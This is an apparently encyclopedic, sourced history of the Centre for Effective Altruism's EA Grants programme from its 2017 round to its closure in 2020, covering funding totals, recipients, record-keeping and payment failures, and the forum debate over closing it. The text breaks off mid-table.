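# CEA's Effective Altruism Grants after the first round, 2018 to 2020

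## The first round of 2017 and the plans for 2018

The introductory essay *Effective altruism in depth* describes effective altruism as a research field and a movement whose members look for the best ways of doing good and try to put them into practice. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is a charity that supports the movement with conferences, an online forum and help for local groups. From June 2017 to April 2020 it also ran Effective Altruism Grants (EA Grants), which gave small grants to individuals and early projects in any cause area.

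CEA started the programme because it knew of people with promising projects and no access to funders. Dalton (2017) wrote in *Announcing Effective Altruism Grants* that few donors directly supported small projects by individuals. Foundations such as the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of effective altruist work, were unlikely to notice such small projects, and private donors rarely had the time or expertise to compare many proposals. CEA offered up to £100,000 per person and capped the total at £500,000. Dalton's examples of what the grants might fund included a book proposal on technological solutions to factory farming, an unpaid internship at a think tank, and a few months off work to volunteer and plan a career.

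EA Grants had funding from the start, unlike EA Ventures, an earlier CEA project that had tried to match new projects with donors. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Announcing grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), Open Philanthropy gave CEA $2.5 million that August, and CEA expected to pass on about half of it, either through EA Grants or as separate grants to local groups.

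### The 2017 round

The Centre for Effective Altruism described the selection in a write-up of September 2017. It had received 722 applications. Three staff members read them first and rejected 413 (57%) that clearly did not meet the criteria. They scored the remaining 309 on track record, values and plans, weighting each by how well they thought it predicted a project's success. Staff then worked down a ranking of the weighted scores, discussed the applicants on whom their scores or opinions differed, and chose 63 to interview.

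Most of the 63 interviewees had three ten-minute interviews, each focused on one of the three headings. People the staff already knew well had only one. If nobody at CEA could judge an applicant's skills, an outside expert held a fourth interview. The team then adjusted the scores and allocated money in rank order until it reached the limit. It then changed individual amounts according to its confidence in the score, the project's risks, what would happen without a grant, and what the applicant could do with a little more money. It selected 22 people, 3% of those who had applied, and passed another 11 to Open Philanthropy.

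Many of the strongest applicants were already heavily involved in the effective altruism community, so the assessors often knew them. One assessor was also an applicant. CEA hid applicants' names during the two written stages, asked staff to recuse themselves from decisions on finalists with whom they had a conflict of interest, and excluded the assessor who had applied from all discussion of that application.

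CEA allocated £369,924 across the 22 grants, a mean of about £16,800, or roughly a sixth of the maximum on offer. Grant sizes varied a good deal. A reader commenting on the write-up singled out £60,000 for rebuilding LessWrong, an online forum about rationality; without it, the mean falls to about £14,800. Another reader calculated the split by cause as 65% to projects serving the effective altruism community, 33% to the long-term future, and 1% each to global health and animal welfare. CEA replied that it had received fewer strong applications on global development than it expected, but also that its own priority was the long-term future and it would have expected some tilt that way.

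Staff had spent about 740 hours on the round by September and expected to spend another 100, mostly on finding mentors and financial compliance. CEA later rounded the total to about 800 hours. That comes to an average of 1.1 hours for each application and 36 for each grant, though applications rejected at first reading took far less time than those that went on to interview.

CEA compared EA Grants with Open Philanthropy by money moved per hour of work, which came to £600 for EA Grants and an estimated £20,000 for Open Philanthropy. The £600 figure is right only if the whole £500,000 budget is divided by 840 hours; the money actually allocated comes to about £440 an hour. CEA thought the comparison was unfair to a new programme, because much of the time had gone into building a grants process from scratch and a large foundation would probably have missed the projects. It estimated that a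 quarter of them would not have happened without a grant, and that the founders of the rest would have spent less time on them.

The cost of these hours is less certain. In a reply to a reader, the person who wrote up the round valued them at £56 each, or £47,040 in all, on top of salaries, but added that a colleague thought the rate should be at least double. At double the rate, the staff time was worth about a quarter of the sum allocated.

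Later CEA texts give a different total for the round. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Grants applications are now open* (2018) says that the 2017 round "distributed around £500,000". The gap of about £130,000 is the part of the budget that CEA held back in 2017 so that it could give more to some of the same recipients if they performed well. The larger figure may mean that CEA later paid out the reserve, or it may just be the budget; the 2018 post does not make clear which. The 2017 write-up itself listed "the £500,000 disseminated" among the programme's costs, a few paragraphs after giving the lower sum of £369,924. The lower sum is safer for comparisons with later years because it is the only one that CEA tied to a set of decisions.

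### Lessons and changes

Some of the mistakes CEA listed were about communication. It had barely advertised the round at first, then announced it in a newsletter shortly before the deadline, then moved the deadline by two days. It received 722 applications, far more than it had expected, so it had less time for each one and replied late. It also did not properly tell applicants about the delays.

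CEA's mistake over education probably hurt applicants more. Dalton's announcement had invited applications for master's degrees and doctorates. A reader commented that the three-week deadline was tight, and was told that CEA wanted to decide before the academic year began because it expected funding for study to be one of the main uses of the grants. CEA then found that its charitable objects, the legal purposes on which it may spend money, did not allow it to pay for education at all. The announcement had warned in general terms that the law might rule out some types of project, and Open Philanthropy agreed to consider some of the academic applicants.

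Staff had also struggled with proposals outside their own knowledge. They turned most of these down, sent a few to Open Philanthropy, and began looking for outside experts to help in future. CEA said it was unlikely to make grants for longer than a year, but did not rule them out. It expected to run a similar process again "in a fraction of the time", now that the groundwork was in place.

A reader asked whether CEA would evaluate the projects once they had finished. The write-up's author said yes and suggested two checks. One would compare what a recipient had done with the objectives in the application, partly to meet legal requirements. The other would be a rough numerical estimate of the value produced, both in the world and for the recipient's own development. But the author was to leave the project on 6 October and described all this as a recommendation to their successor. The successor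 was Kerry Vaughan, who had just taken charge and also led CEA's new Individual Outreach Team, which looked for promising people and tried to help them have more impact.

### The plan for 2018

CEA published *CEA's 2017 review and 2018 plans* on 18 December 2017. According to the report, the first round gave £370,000 to 21 projects, one fewer than the 22 candidates in September. The report does not explain the difference. It also gives examples of "early wins": people were using the new LessWrong site, grant recipient David Denkenberger had published his work and founded an organisation, and some of the machine learning researchers had produced publications. CEA thought it was too early to assess the full effect of the grants.

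CEA expected a budget of around £2 million for 2018, four times the previous year's cap. It planned to accept applications all year, reviewing and answering urgent ones quickly and reviewing the rest every quarter. In a reply under the September write-up, someone then running the programme said the form would open by the end of the month and stay open. We found no sign that year-round applications ever began.

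CEA also planned two changes to how it chose grantees. It would judge applicants more by who they were and less by what they proposed, and it gave three reasons. Most plans were speculative and would change anyway. CEA had little capacity to monitor projects, so it needed to trust the people running them. And it could become good at assessing people, but not expert in every subject. The second change was to go further towards "hits-based giving", Open Philanthropy's term for funding risky projects in the expectation that a few large successes will make up for many failures.

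The Centre for Effective Altruism posted the same report on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers questioned parts of it. One thought the emphasis on people was reasonable but feared it would reduce diversity by favouring applicants who could philosophise like Oxford academics. The worry has some force, since the 2017 assessors had found that the best applicants tended to be people they knew, and a stranger can at least submit a written plan on equal terms.

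The same reader suspected that £2 million was too little. The reply was that CEA would want to fund more projects than it could afford in 2017, but had already picked much of the "low-hanging fruit", so there would be less left to fund. The writer added, "I'm not taking that number too seriously", and said that CEA should raise more money if more projects deserved it. The reply now appears on the forum without a name. A commenter under *Update on CEA's EA Grants Program* (2019), a post by the programme's later head, Nicole Ross, attributed it to "the former head of EA Grants". CEA's write-up had identified Vaughan as the head, so Vaughan probably wrote the reply.

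So the £2 million was a loose guess at demand. The exchange doesn't cover the staff time needed to grant that much. At the 2017 mean grant size, £2 million would have paid for about 119 grants. At the 2017 rate of 36 hours per grant, these would have taken about 4,300 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. Larger grants and a quicker process would have reduced this, perhaps by a lot. But the Individual Outreach Team, which had existed only since September, was also planning quarterly retreats and regular mentoring.

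### EA Funds and Community Building Grants

EA Grants was one of several funding sources connected with CEA, and Ross later acknowledged that applicants had been unsure whether to apply to it or to EA Funds.

EA Funds, which CEA launched in March 2017, is a set of funds for different causes. Donors of any size give to the fund of their choice, and that fund's grantmakers decide who receives the money. For EA Grants, CEA staff made the decisions, and CEA planned to raise the money from at most a handful of donors because it thought that raising it more widely would not be worth the effort.

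Two of the funds supported similar work to EA Grants. The Centre for Effective Altruism set out their scope in October 2018, when it replaced single managers with teams. The Long-Term Future Fund supported causes that bear on humanity's long-term future, with a preference for research on existential risks and above all for work to make advanced AI robust and beneficial. In 2026 EA Funds announced that this fund was closing, after more than 820 grants, and opened a Transformative AI Fund with much the same scope. The Meta Fund, called the EA Community Fund until October 2018 and later the EA Infrastructure Fund, supported projects that help other effective altruist work. Its managers planned some grants to new projects, and CEA acknowledged that this might overlap with EA Grants. In June 2017 Dalton had already named the Community Fund among the donors to whom CEA might pass applications that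 it did not fund itself.

In February 2018 CEA opened a separate, narrower programme, Community Building Grants, to pay the organisers of local effective altruism groups (Centre for Effective Altruism, *Announcing Effective Altruism Community Building Grants*, 2018). Grants ran from $5,000 to $100,000. The standard award for a full-time organiser was $35,000 for a year's living costs plus $10,000 for the group's expenses. The first call for EA Grants had listed running a local group as an example, so the new programme took over part of EA Grants' scope. It also took staff time, and CEA later gave its launch as one reason EA Grants did not reopen to the public in early 2018.

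## Grants by referral and the public round of autumn 2018

CEA had planned to open EA Grants to the public in early 2018, but it gave grants only by referral until September. It then held a four-week public round, the programme's second and last.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) later explained that it did not have enough staff to process the applications it expected. It chose to spend staff time on launching Community Building Grants and on the Individual Outreach Team's retreats. In its monthly update for March, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2018) described a first retreat for about 20 people and a rough plan to hold another event every month for the rest of the year. Community Building Grants drew more than 30 applications, and CEA expected interviews and decisions to last until the start of June.

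### The opening dates

CEA probably missed its first target date, in February 2018. The undated forum reply that promised an open form "by the end of the month" probably comes from that February, because a forum user's later list of CEA's over-optimistic announcements begins with one from the middle of that month. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update, February 2018* (2018) set out the charity's priorities for the year without mentioning EA Grants.

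On 1 April, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) reported in *CEA update, April 2018* (2018) that the programme had not reopened. It blamed the delay on the planning fallacy (the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take) and on having been too ambitious about how many projects one team could handle. It now planned to reopen the programme by the end of June.

No public form had opened by the end of June. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update, July 2018* (2018) gave no new date but named EA Grants as one of two main priorities for the third quarter, alongside a new online forum. CEA wanted to build the systems needed to give grants to many more people. The update also reported a new £2 million grant from Open Philanthropy, and noted that Nick Beckstead, who had investigated the grant for the foundation, was a CEA trustee. CEA had once expected a budget of the same size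 for EA Grants alone, but this money was for all its work, including conferences, local groups and higher salaries. Still, CEA specifically mentioned that the money would support its two grant programmes, so a lack of staff seems a better explanation for the delay than a lack of funds.

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update, August 2018* (2018) gave a third date, the end of October. This time CEA opened the public form about six weeks ahead of schedule, on 17 September.

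The first two dates probably did more harm than announcing that the programme was closed for the year would have done. Each was at most three months away, so people with projects had a reason to wait for CEA instead of looking for money elsewhere.

### The referral round

CEA described the referral round as a stopgap. It sent a link to the application form to some community members whose judgement it trusted, who could pass it on to people with promising projects. This saved staff time because fewer applications came in and the referrers had already done much of the sifting.

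It is less clear how strictly CEA kept to referrals. In April it invited newsletter readers who seemed promising candidates, or knew one, to complete a short form. If the project looked suitable, CEA would send a more detailed form and hold an interview over Skype. So for at least part of the spring, newsletter readers could apply without a referrer. By August the newsletter instead asked readers who knew "especially promising" candidates to contact Kerry Vaughan.

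Some applicants reached the final stage but did not receive a grant, including one with a proposal called the Giving Game Project. According to that applicant, CEA's main concern was whether the project could use more money.

The Centre for Effective Altruism named two drawbacks of making grants by referral. It was less likely to find projects by people outside its own networks, and some people who might have developed a good project may never have done so because they did not know that money was still available. The second drawback is hard to measure because there are no applications to count for projects that were never developed.

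Both problems were probably worse than they would have been a year earlier. In 2018 the manager of the Long-Term Future Fund and the Community Fund had come to favour established organisations, partly because EA Grants now existed to support new ones. But EA Grants was not advertising for applicants that summer, so a newcomer without contacts at CEA had few places to seek funding.

### Amounts and recipients

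By September CEA had agreed to fund 22 referral grants totaling about $850,000, an average of about $38,600. The 2017 round also had 22 recipients, but their grants averaged £16,800, or about $22,500 at the rate CEA used in its write-up of that round ($75 to £56). The average referral grant was about 70% larger than the 2017 average.

The difference may be smaller. If CEA later paid out the £130,000 it had held back from the first round, the 2017 mean would be about $30,400, and the average referral grant would be only about a quarter larger. In either case, a few big grants could account for much of the increase, which can't be ruled out because CEA did not publish the individual amounts. The $850,000 is the total CEA committed, and some recipients waited a long time for their money.

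At the same exchange rate, $850,000 is about £635,000, or roughly a third of the £2 million CEA had expected to grant in 2018. CEA said the referral round took "substantially less staff time" than the 2017 round, but did not say how many hours it took.

CEA disclosed seven recipients in two places. The Centre for Effective Altruism listed five examples when it announced the public round:

- a project offering productivity coaching to effective altruists
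- several recent graduates, who would spend six months on short independent projects to work out which cause to pursue
- a researcher moving from traditional political science into AI politics and strategy
- Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that helps people start new charities
- research on the psychology of effective and ineffective altruism

Two more recipients appeared in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is Fundraising for 2019*, a late-2018 appeal to donors. One was the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, which was building support in the UK Parliament for attention to the long-term future. The other was a researcher who was advising philanthropists on tens of millions of dollars in donations. The appeal also mentions 22 Community Building Grants, which are separate from the 22 EA Grants.

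Only two of the seven recipients are named, and at least 15 grants have no public description. CEA presumably chose examples it was proud of to show donors and applicants, so they are a poor guide to the rest. They suggest that the referral round was as broad as the first, since they range from a parliamentary group to a few graduates who had not yet chosen a cause.

Another possible recipient was the EA Summit, a conference organised by Paradigm Academy. CEA said in its August newsletter that it had made a grant to support the event, but did not say which budget the money came from.

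The political scientist is the only one of the seven recipients whose work CEA explicitly connected with AI, and that work concerned politics and strategy rather than technical safety. Some of the grants CEA didn't describe may have gone to AI safety researchers, but the disclosed examples can't be used to estimate how many.

The Long-Term Future Fund soon became a clearer source of money for such people. In its *April 2019 grant recommendations* (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019), it proposed 23 grants totalling $923,150, 20 of them to named individuals. The grants included $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student working on how to limit an AI system's impact on its surroundings, and $39,000 for Robert Miles to make videos about AI alignment. The mean grant was about $40,100, close to that of the referral round.

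### The public round

The public round ran from 17 September to 14 October. CEA began reading applications before the deadline and told people that applying early was to their advantage. The process had five stages: a short application, a long application, a reference check, an interview and a final decision.

The short application was the main change from 2017. CEA had been able to reject many of that year's applications after a brief look, either because the project was not in a plausibly important area or because the applicant showed no sign of sharing effective altruist values. A short form would save those applicants time. CEA also suspected that the 2017 form had been daunting enough to put off some good candidates, even though it had deliberately avoided asking for multi-page proposals that year because they would take too much effort for grants of this size.

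CEA planned to send invitations between 19 and 26 October to the best 100 applicants, who could then complete the long application. The limit protected staff from the surge of applications they expected after a year without a public round. In 2017, 309 applications had survived the first reading, so the limit would have cut about two thirds of the plausible candidates from a similar field. The easier form encouraged more people to apply, which probably made the competition stiffer.

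CEA acknowledged that it would have to reject some applicants whom it might have funded after a closer look. It planned to identify them and ask them to apply again later. It expected to hold another public round in early 2019, but that round never took place.

The long application asked for three references. CEA would email each referee a short survey about their relationship with the applicant, and might phone them if the decision was close. In 2017 it had asked for references only when it needed more information. The change let applicants CEA did not know show that someone could vouch for them, although a referee CEA knew would presumably carry more weight. CEA did not say whether it would hide applicants' names from the assessors, as it had in the written stages of the first round.

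Interviews and reference checks followed for the strongest candidates, and CEA expected to make its final decisions in early December.

### The criteria

The Centre for Effective Altruism asked three questions about each project: how valuable it was, whether the applicant was well suited to it, and what would happen without a grant. It planned to examine large requests much more thoroughly than small ones.

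A project could be valuable if it achieved something directly, gave the person running it useful skills or experience, or produced knowledge that others could use, and any one of these was enough. CEA's example was early work by the charity Charity Science, which EA Grants had not funded. Charity Science tried writing grant applications on behalf of effective charities and did not raise the money it hoped for, but others learned from the attempt whether this kind of fundraising was worth trying.

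CEA assessed applicants on their understanding of effective altruism and commitment to it, their ability, drive and judgement, and evidence that they had run projects independently. It also considered whether they had the skills and knowledge the project required. The published criteria are not weighted, so they do not show whether CEA kept to its plan to judge people more than proposals.

CEA now used what would happen without a grant as one of its three main tests. In 2017 it had considered this mainly to adjust the size of a grant after ranking the candidates. If an applicant's alternative plans seemed better than the project, CEA might discuss that with them. If the applicant could easily raise money elsewhere, CEA might encourage them to do so.

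CEA thought this last test should favour people who were less well known in the community and projects outside the established causes, since neither was likely to find other funding. The reasoning is sound, but it can conflict with the test of the applicant, because someone unknown to the community has a harder time proving commitment to its principles. The same reasoning also counts against the referral round, which had selected people who already had a well-connected supporter and so, in many cases, a better chance of finding money without CEA.

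Any cause area was eligible. Requests ranged from a few thousand dollars for conference travel to $100,000 for starting an organisation. CEA generally expected to commit less than $130,000 to a project, though it allowed for exceptions. The 2017 limit was almost the same, at £100,000, or about $134,000 at CEA's exchange rate. CEA still would not pay graduate school tuition, but it could pay related costs such as living expenses during an internship.

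### An invented application

Suppose a vet wants to spend six months finding out why fish farms do not use equipment that stuns fish before slaughter. She asks for $45,000, with $36,000 for living costs and travel and $9,000 for tuition on a master's course in economics. The vet, her project and the judgements below are invented; only the stages and criteria are CEA's.

A hypothetical applicant sends in the short form in late September. Animal welfare is a plausible cause area and she has volunteered for an animal charity for two years, so staff have no reason to reject her at once. In late October they rank the applications. If she comes 101st, she gets a message suggesting that she apply again another time. If she comes 80th, she fills in the long form and names three referees. One of them, a former employer, confirms that she once ran a field study on her own.

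She has an interview in November. The assessors doubt that any farm will change its practice because of her work, but they think animal charities could use the findings to decide whether to campaign on the issue. She knows fish farms well, and the reference suggests she can work without supervision. Without a grant she would go back to her practice, and the foundations she has approached do not fund individuals. All this counts in her favour. In December CEA could offer her the $36,000 but would have to refuse the tuition.

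### Who ran the programme

According to Ross, various staff members managed the grants alongside their other jobs from June 2017 to December 2018. CEA's 2018 updates clearly connect only one of them, Vaughan, with the programme. He received applications for the evaluator's job in April and suggestions of grant candidates in August. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update, September 2018* (2018) also credits him with the announcement of the public round. None of this establishes who decided on each referral grant.

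CEA took most of the year to find a full-time evaluator. In April it sought a part-time evaluator on contract and planned to hire the first qualified applicant, expecting to advertise a full-time post later. It included that post in a general hiring round that closed on 16 July. By the end of September, CEA was holding in-person trials and making offers for some of its vacancies.

CEA chose Nicole Ross and announced her appointment in its *CEA update, October/November 2018* (2018). She was then finishing a research analyst programme at Open Philanthropy, where she was also gathering feedback on EA Grants, and was due to start a three-month trial at CEA in December. CEA had wanted a full-time evaluator so that it could reliably keep applications open. But she arrived in the month when it planned to finish the round, so people with other work did most of the reading and interviewing.

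### The outcome

CEA kept to the early part of its timetable. According to a CEA update, staff had reviewed the short applications and asked some applicants for detailed proposals by the start of November, and were about to begin interviews. The update does not include the number of applicants.

Some time after Ross joined, she told a forum user that CEA had made most of the decisions and paid out the money, with a few exceptions. She was probably talking about the autumn round, though she did not name it.

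CEA had still not announced the round's total by January 2020. Ross put the programme's past funding at under $1 million a year. If that holds for 2018, the $850,000 in referral grants leaves less than $150,000 for the public round. But her figure was rough, and CEA may have counted some or all of the public round's grants towards 2019.

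## The 2019 repairs, eleven grants and the closure in April 2020

EA Grants had been running for eighteen months when Nicole Ross became its first full-time manager in December 2018. She had worked on research and grants operations at the Open Philanthropy Project and GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. Her first job at CEA was to find out what the previous part-time managers had promised and to whom.

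CEA changed its own leadership at almost the same time. Its chief executive, Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, left in January 2019; the announcement on CEA's blog is dated 8 February. Max Dalton, the head of content, ran the charity as interim director and took the post permanently in October. On 30 April, CEA added a note to its fundraising appeal to say that the change had delayed its review of 2018 and its plans for 2019, and that it might not publish either that year.

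The interim period probably affected EA Grants too. In an appendix to its review of 2019, the Centre for Effective Altruism wrote that from January to October it focused on running its existing projects better and avoided irreversible changes, to leave the next director free to choose. Its groups team felt it had no mandate to set a clear strategy. Closing a grant programme is hard to undo, and Ross first publicly raised the possibility of closing EA Grants on 8 November, a few weeks after Dalton's appointment.

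### What Ross found

Ross interviewed former staff, grant recipients and others who had dealt with the programme, and reviewed the documents from its first 18 months. In her November post, she reported that CEA had kept no well-organised record of who had applied or which applications were under consideration, approved or rejected. Staff had sometimes promised grants verbally without fully documenting them. CEA therefore struggled to keep track of its outstanding commitments and of the people still waiting for an answer, and it took much longer than it should have to prepare for its independent audit.

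CEA also lacked a proper system for paying grants. At least one recipient waited about a year to receive the money after being promised it. Ross had first put the delays at "up to six months" but corrected the post after CEA learned of the longer case, adding that there might be others. By then she had been in the job for eleven months and had reviewed the files extensively, so the late discovery is a sign of how poor the records were.

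Ross knew of cases in which late payment had contributed to recipients' financial or career difficulties, but she did not describe them or say how many there were. Late payment could cause such difficulties because the programme paid individuals' living costs, and someone promised a grant might leave a job or turn down other work. Ross apologised on CEA's behalf and wrote that the programme had "caused significant harm through delays and poor communication".

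In an earlier reply to a forum user, Ross had said that some decisions and payments were still very late because of staff changes, an internal audit of CEA's legal processes, and complications with a few of the applications. The audit was part of the repairs, so the repairs probably made some applicants wait longer.

CEA had also never explained how EA Grants fitted alongside EA Funds or the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports work on existential risks, and people applied to EA Grants with projects that did not suit it. Applicants were still confused about where to apply in November 2019. In the comments under Ross's post, Aaron Gertler, who moderated the forum for CEA, wrote that the Meta Fund had no open application form. Another user then linked to one, according to which applications were open continuously.

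Some of the grants seemed exciting or promising to Ross. Others concerned her, or she lacked the information to judge them. When a reader asked for examples, she replied only in general terms. Some recipients had started projects with good results, which she thought was a reasonable outcome for hits-based giving. She thought other grants had created or increased risks without doing much good. In a fuller review, she would consider the risks from the incentives a grant creates for other people in the community, its effect on young fields such as AI safety, and the spread of hazardous information. She did not link any of these risks to a particular grant.

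### The repairs

In its mid-2019 update, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) reported that Ross had focused on finishing decisions left over from earlier rounds and on improving documentation and due diligence, the checks a funder makes before it pays. She was now rebuilding the internal systems. CEA's operations team handled the payments, and CEA hired a contractor to process grants.

By November CEA had a consolidated set of records, and Ross had found the documents that it needed for its UK audit in August. She had also set up a way to monitor grants in progress and assess them at the end, which the programme had not done consistently before. Faster payment was the improvement that mattered most to recipients. CEA now routinely paid within a month of having correct bank details, which Ross considered normal for a grantmaker. That month does not include the time CEA took to reach a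 decision, which had accounted for some of the worst waits.

Community Building Grants also paid late, missing some deadlines that spring. CEA responded by moving the programme's administration to the operations team that already paid EA Grants. Ross, the first full-time manager of EA Grants, spent some of her time on Community Building Grants during 2019.

### Grants without a round

CEA had planned a public round for early 2019 but dropped it without telling anyone. Ross acknowledged in November that it should have given a clear update. In its review of the year, CEA explained that it had made fewer grants so that it could improve operations, develop a strategy and decide whether to keep the programme in-house. A public call would have brought in hundreds more applications while Ross was still working out which earlier applicants were waiting for an answer.

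At first, she does not seem to have ruled out another round. Soon after she started, she told one forum user to write to her if an urgent opportunity came up "before the next grant round opens". By November she thought another round unlikely, though people could still sign up for an alert.

Meanwhile Ross decided on some long-pending applications and a few urgent requests. She also looked for candidates, travelling in 2019 to Prague for a reunion held by the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and to Stockholm for EAGxNordics, an effective altruism conference. Ross believed she would not have felt confident making two of her grants without the people she met on these trips. In a few test cases, she also approached talented people to encourage them to apply and helped applicants improve their plans.

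This approach helped a few people whom a busy assessor might have passed over. But like the referral round, it depended on whom the grantmaker happened to meet, and the invitation to send urgent requests reached mainly people who read her comments on the forum.

Ross publicly explained one of her refusals, to fund the general costs of the EA Hotel, with its founder's agreement. The hotel, in Blackpool, England, gave cheap or free lodging to people working on effective altruist projects. She had doubts about its management, including how it chose guests and projects; about possible problems among the residents and the handling of a staffing issue; and about how it had dealt with publicity. She offered to help it find a good project and community manager, and to consider topping up that person's funding if the hotel found its running costs elsewhere.

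### The money

CEA gave two totals for the grants made under Ross, and both are far below what it spent on the programme in 2019.

| What CEA counted | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 11 grants | December 2018 to November 2019 | about $150,000 |
| 11 grants | 2019 and early 2020 | $199,862 |
| Spending on EA Grants | 2019 | $738,898 |
| Budget for EA Grants | 2019 | $816,000 |

The first total comes from Ross's November post and the others from CEA's annual review. The two grant totals differ by about $50,000, although both cover 11 grants. CEA may have raised some of the amounts after November, or the two lists may not contain the same grants, because Ross's count starts in December 2018 and the review's in January 2019. The average grant was about $13,600 or $18,200, depending on the total used, which is less than half the average in the referral round.

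Even if CEA paid all $199,862 within 2019, about $539,000 of the $738,898 in spending went on something else. A misprint is unlikely, because the five lines in CEA's table add up to its stated total of $6.24 million. Staff costs could account for some of the money, if CEA included them, but even a generous $150,000 for one manager and a share of a contractor would leave almost $390,000 unexplained.

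The most likely explanation is that CEA was paying grants it had promised earlier. It had committed about $850,000 in the referral round alone and planned to decide on the autumn round in early December 2018, so many of those payments could have been made in 2019. The budget is consistent with this. CEA said that reduced grantmaking through EA Grants was one reason it underspent in 2019, but the programme spent only $77,000 less than its own budget. If the $816,000 budget had been meant entirely for new grants, making only 11 small ones would have left much more of it unspent.

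CEA's public accounts neither confirm this nor rule it out. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023), which covers its American charity in 2019, has no line for EA Grants. The charity paid $562,188 to 47 individuals in the United States and about $262,500 to 21 abroad, all for "research projects and other charitable projects". Those sums cover every programme, and EA Funds also supported individuals. The return lists another $410,134 in grants under "outreach and other project support", again without naming the programmes.

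The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2021* includes, for comparison, the British charity's figures for the year to June 2020. Those figures have no line for EA Grants either. Across all programmes, the charity owed £315,100 in unpaid grants at the start of that year and £420,486 at the end. It records a grant as spending once it is obliged to pay, even if it has not yet paid.

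That rule makes it harder to explain the $539,000 by older promises. If CEA used the same rule for its programme table, a grant properly recorded in 2018 would count as 2018 spending, even if CEA paid it later. Only promises that went unrecorded until 2019, or decisions that slipped into the new year, would add to the 2019 figure. This is possible, given Ross's account of undocumented promises, but nobody at CEA has said that it happened, so the $539,000 remains unexplained. The table is also approximate. CEA had no separate accounting codes for its projects in 2019 and called its project-level figures "directionally correct" but not "hyper-precise".

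Almost all the programme's money since Ross's arrival had come from one anonymous donor. Ross did not know who the donor was or what they planned to do next. As far as she knew, no donor had ever promised EA Grants money for several years ahead.

### The argument over closing

Ross thought EA Grants was doing some good, especially now that CEA had fixed most of the earlier problems, but she doubted that it did enough that other funders could not do. Many people were applying to both EA Grants and EA Funds, and she was testing whether EA Funds could decide quickly enough to take over the urgent cases. She listed three things that other effective altruist funders had not covered: urgent grants, building networks outside the United States and Britain, and seeking out candidates or helping them with their applications. EA Grants had itself done little of the last two.

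The Meta Fund did overlap with EA Grants. In August 2019 it paid $466,000 to nine recipients, after an increase in promising applications from early-stage organisations, according to EA Funds' *July 2019* (2019). EA Coaching received $23,000, and EA Grants had funded a productivity coaching project, perhaps the same one, in 2018. But $320,000 of the round went to two recipients, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours and CEA's own Community Building Grants.

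Milan Griffes objected in the comments under Ross's post that several independent grantmakers with overlapping interests would offset one another's biases. He attributed the idea to "Oliver", evidently Oliver Habryka of the Long-Term Future Fund. Ross agreed in principle but thought the drawbacks were too great in this case, because CEA had few staff and needed to narrow its focus after taking on too many things in the past. When asked what mattered more, she gave the example of reducing risks, such as by coordinating advice for people about to give a talk to foreign government officials.

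Jan Kulveit expected the closure to concentrate influence. He thought Community Building Grants would become the only source of money for some kinds of community work, and the Long-Term Future Fund could become too powerful a funder of small, new projects on existential risk. The fund published reasons for its grants, many of them Habryka's, and Kulveit feared that recipients would feel obliged to follow a funder's opinions, or that applicants would shape their plans to match them. The decisions themselves did not worry him. He also thought starting a new organisation would become riskier and some projects would fit neither fund's remit. He suggested that more funds with deliberately overlapping remits, or separate funds for different regions, could reduce these problems.

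Ross accepted most of this and asked for ideas. The point about community building puzzled her because EA Grants had not overlapped with Community Building Grants in her time, though the two had been less clearly separated before.

Kulveit's argument applies better to the programme CEA had planned than to the one it was running. In its April 2019 round alone, the Long-Term Future Fund recommended more than four times as much money as EA Grants gave across all causes in over a year. The fund was already dominant, so keeping EA Grants at its 2019 size would have changed little. To provide a real second opinion, EA Grants would have needed more money and staff, which CEA did not want to give it.

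Hauke Hillebrandt asked whether projects that support effective altruism would get less funding or whether the money would move to the Meta Fund. Ross answered that this was up to the donors. She hoped the Meta Fund's managers would tell them if it ran short, but to her knowledge that had not happened, even with EA Grants paying out so little that year. She suspected that small projects lacked feedback and support more than money. When another user asked whether this had always been so, she said she was very uncertain because she had not been closely involved in funding individuals before joining CEA.

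That anonymous user kept asking about money into the new year. In January 2020, Ross calculated that EA Funds had grown by about 30%, or $1.3 million, between 2018 and 2019. EA Grants had historically given less than $1 million a year, so another year of similar growth would replace that funding. She added that if the number of good opportunities also grew, many could still go unfunded.

The user thought they would multiply, and that EA Funds would therefore have to grow by more than the amount EA Grants had provided. A larger share of the money would also go to established organisations, which EA Grants did not support, and individuals working on global poverty would have no obvious funder, because the fund for that cause did not make grants to individuals. Ross's calculation does not address these last two points, since a larger total does not help an applicant no fund will consider.

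Ryan Carey suggested a compromise in which EA Grants, perhaps under a new name, would become a separate option within EA Funds. This would keep an extra independent grantmaker, clarify the difference between the programmes and save perhaps half the overhead. Ross liked the general idea but said it depended on what EA Funds could handle. CEA was still considering a merger when it wrote its review of 2019, but in December 2020 it reported that it had closed EA Grants and redirected applicants to EA Funds. EA Funds was already using Ross's improvements to the handling of grants.

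In April 2020 Ross announced in *Nicole_Ross's Quick takes*, a page of short forum posts, that EA Grants was no longer considering new grants. She had promised in November that closure would not affect money already committed. She directed applicants to the Meta Fund, the Animal Welfare Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, with a deadline of 15 June, which the Meta Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund later brought forward to 12 June. The Global Health and Development Fund was not taking open applications, so people with small projects in that field could not apply anywhere within EA Funds.

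## What CEA published about the grants, and the dispute over it

When EA Grants closed in April 2020, CEA had published a list of its 2017 grant recipients but no complete list of later ones.

### What CEA disclosed

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) published the 2017 list with *Effective Altruism Grants project update*, its September write-up of the first round. Each of the 21 entries has the recipient's name, the amount, the cause and a short description of the project. The grants range from £662, for research on presenting effective altruism in China, to £58,825, for the new LessWrong. Five grants, worth £66,905 or 18% of the total, paid for work or study related to AI. The largest of these, £28,630, went to Amanda Askell for a book on the ethics and risks of AI, to be written with the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves. The list does not include CEA's reasons for choosing each project.

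CEA disclosed much less about its later grants.

| Grants | Recipients CEA disclosed | Total CEA disclosed |
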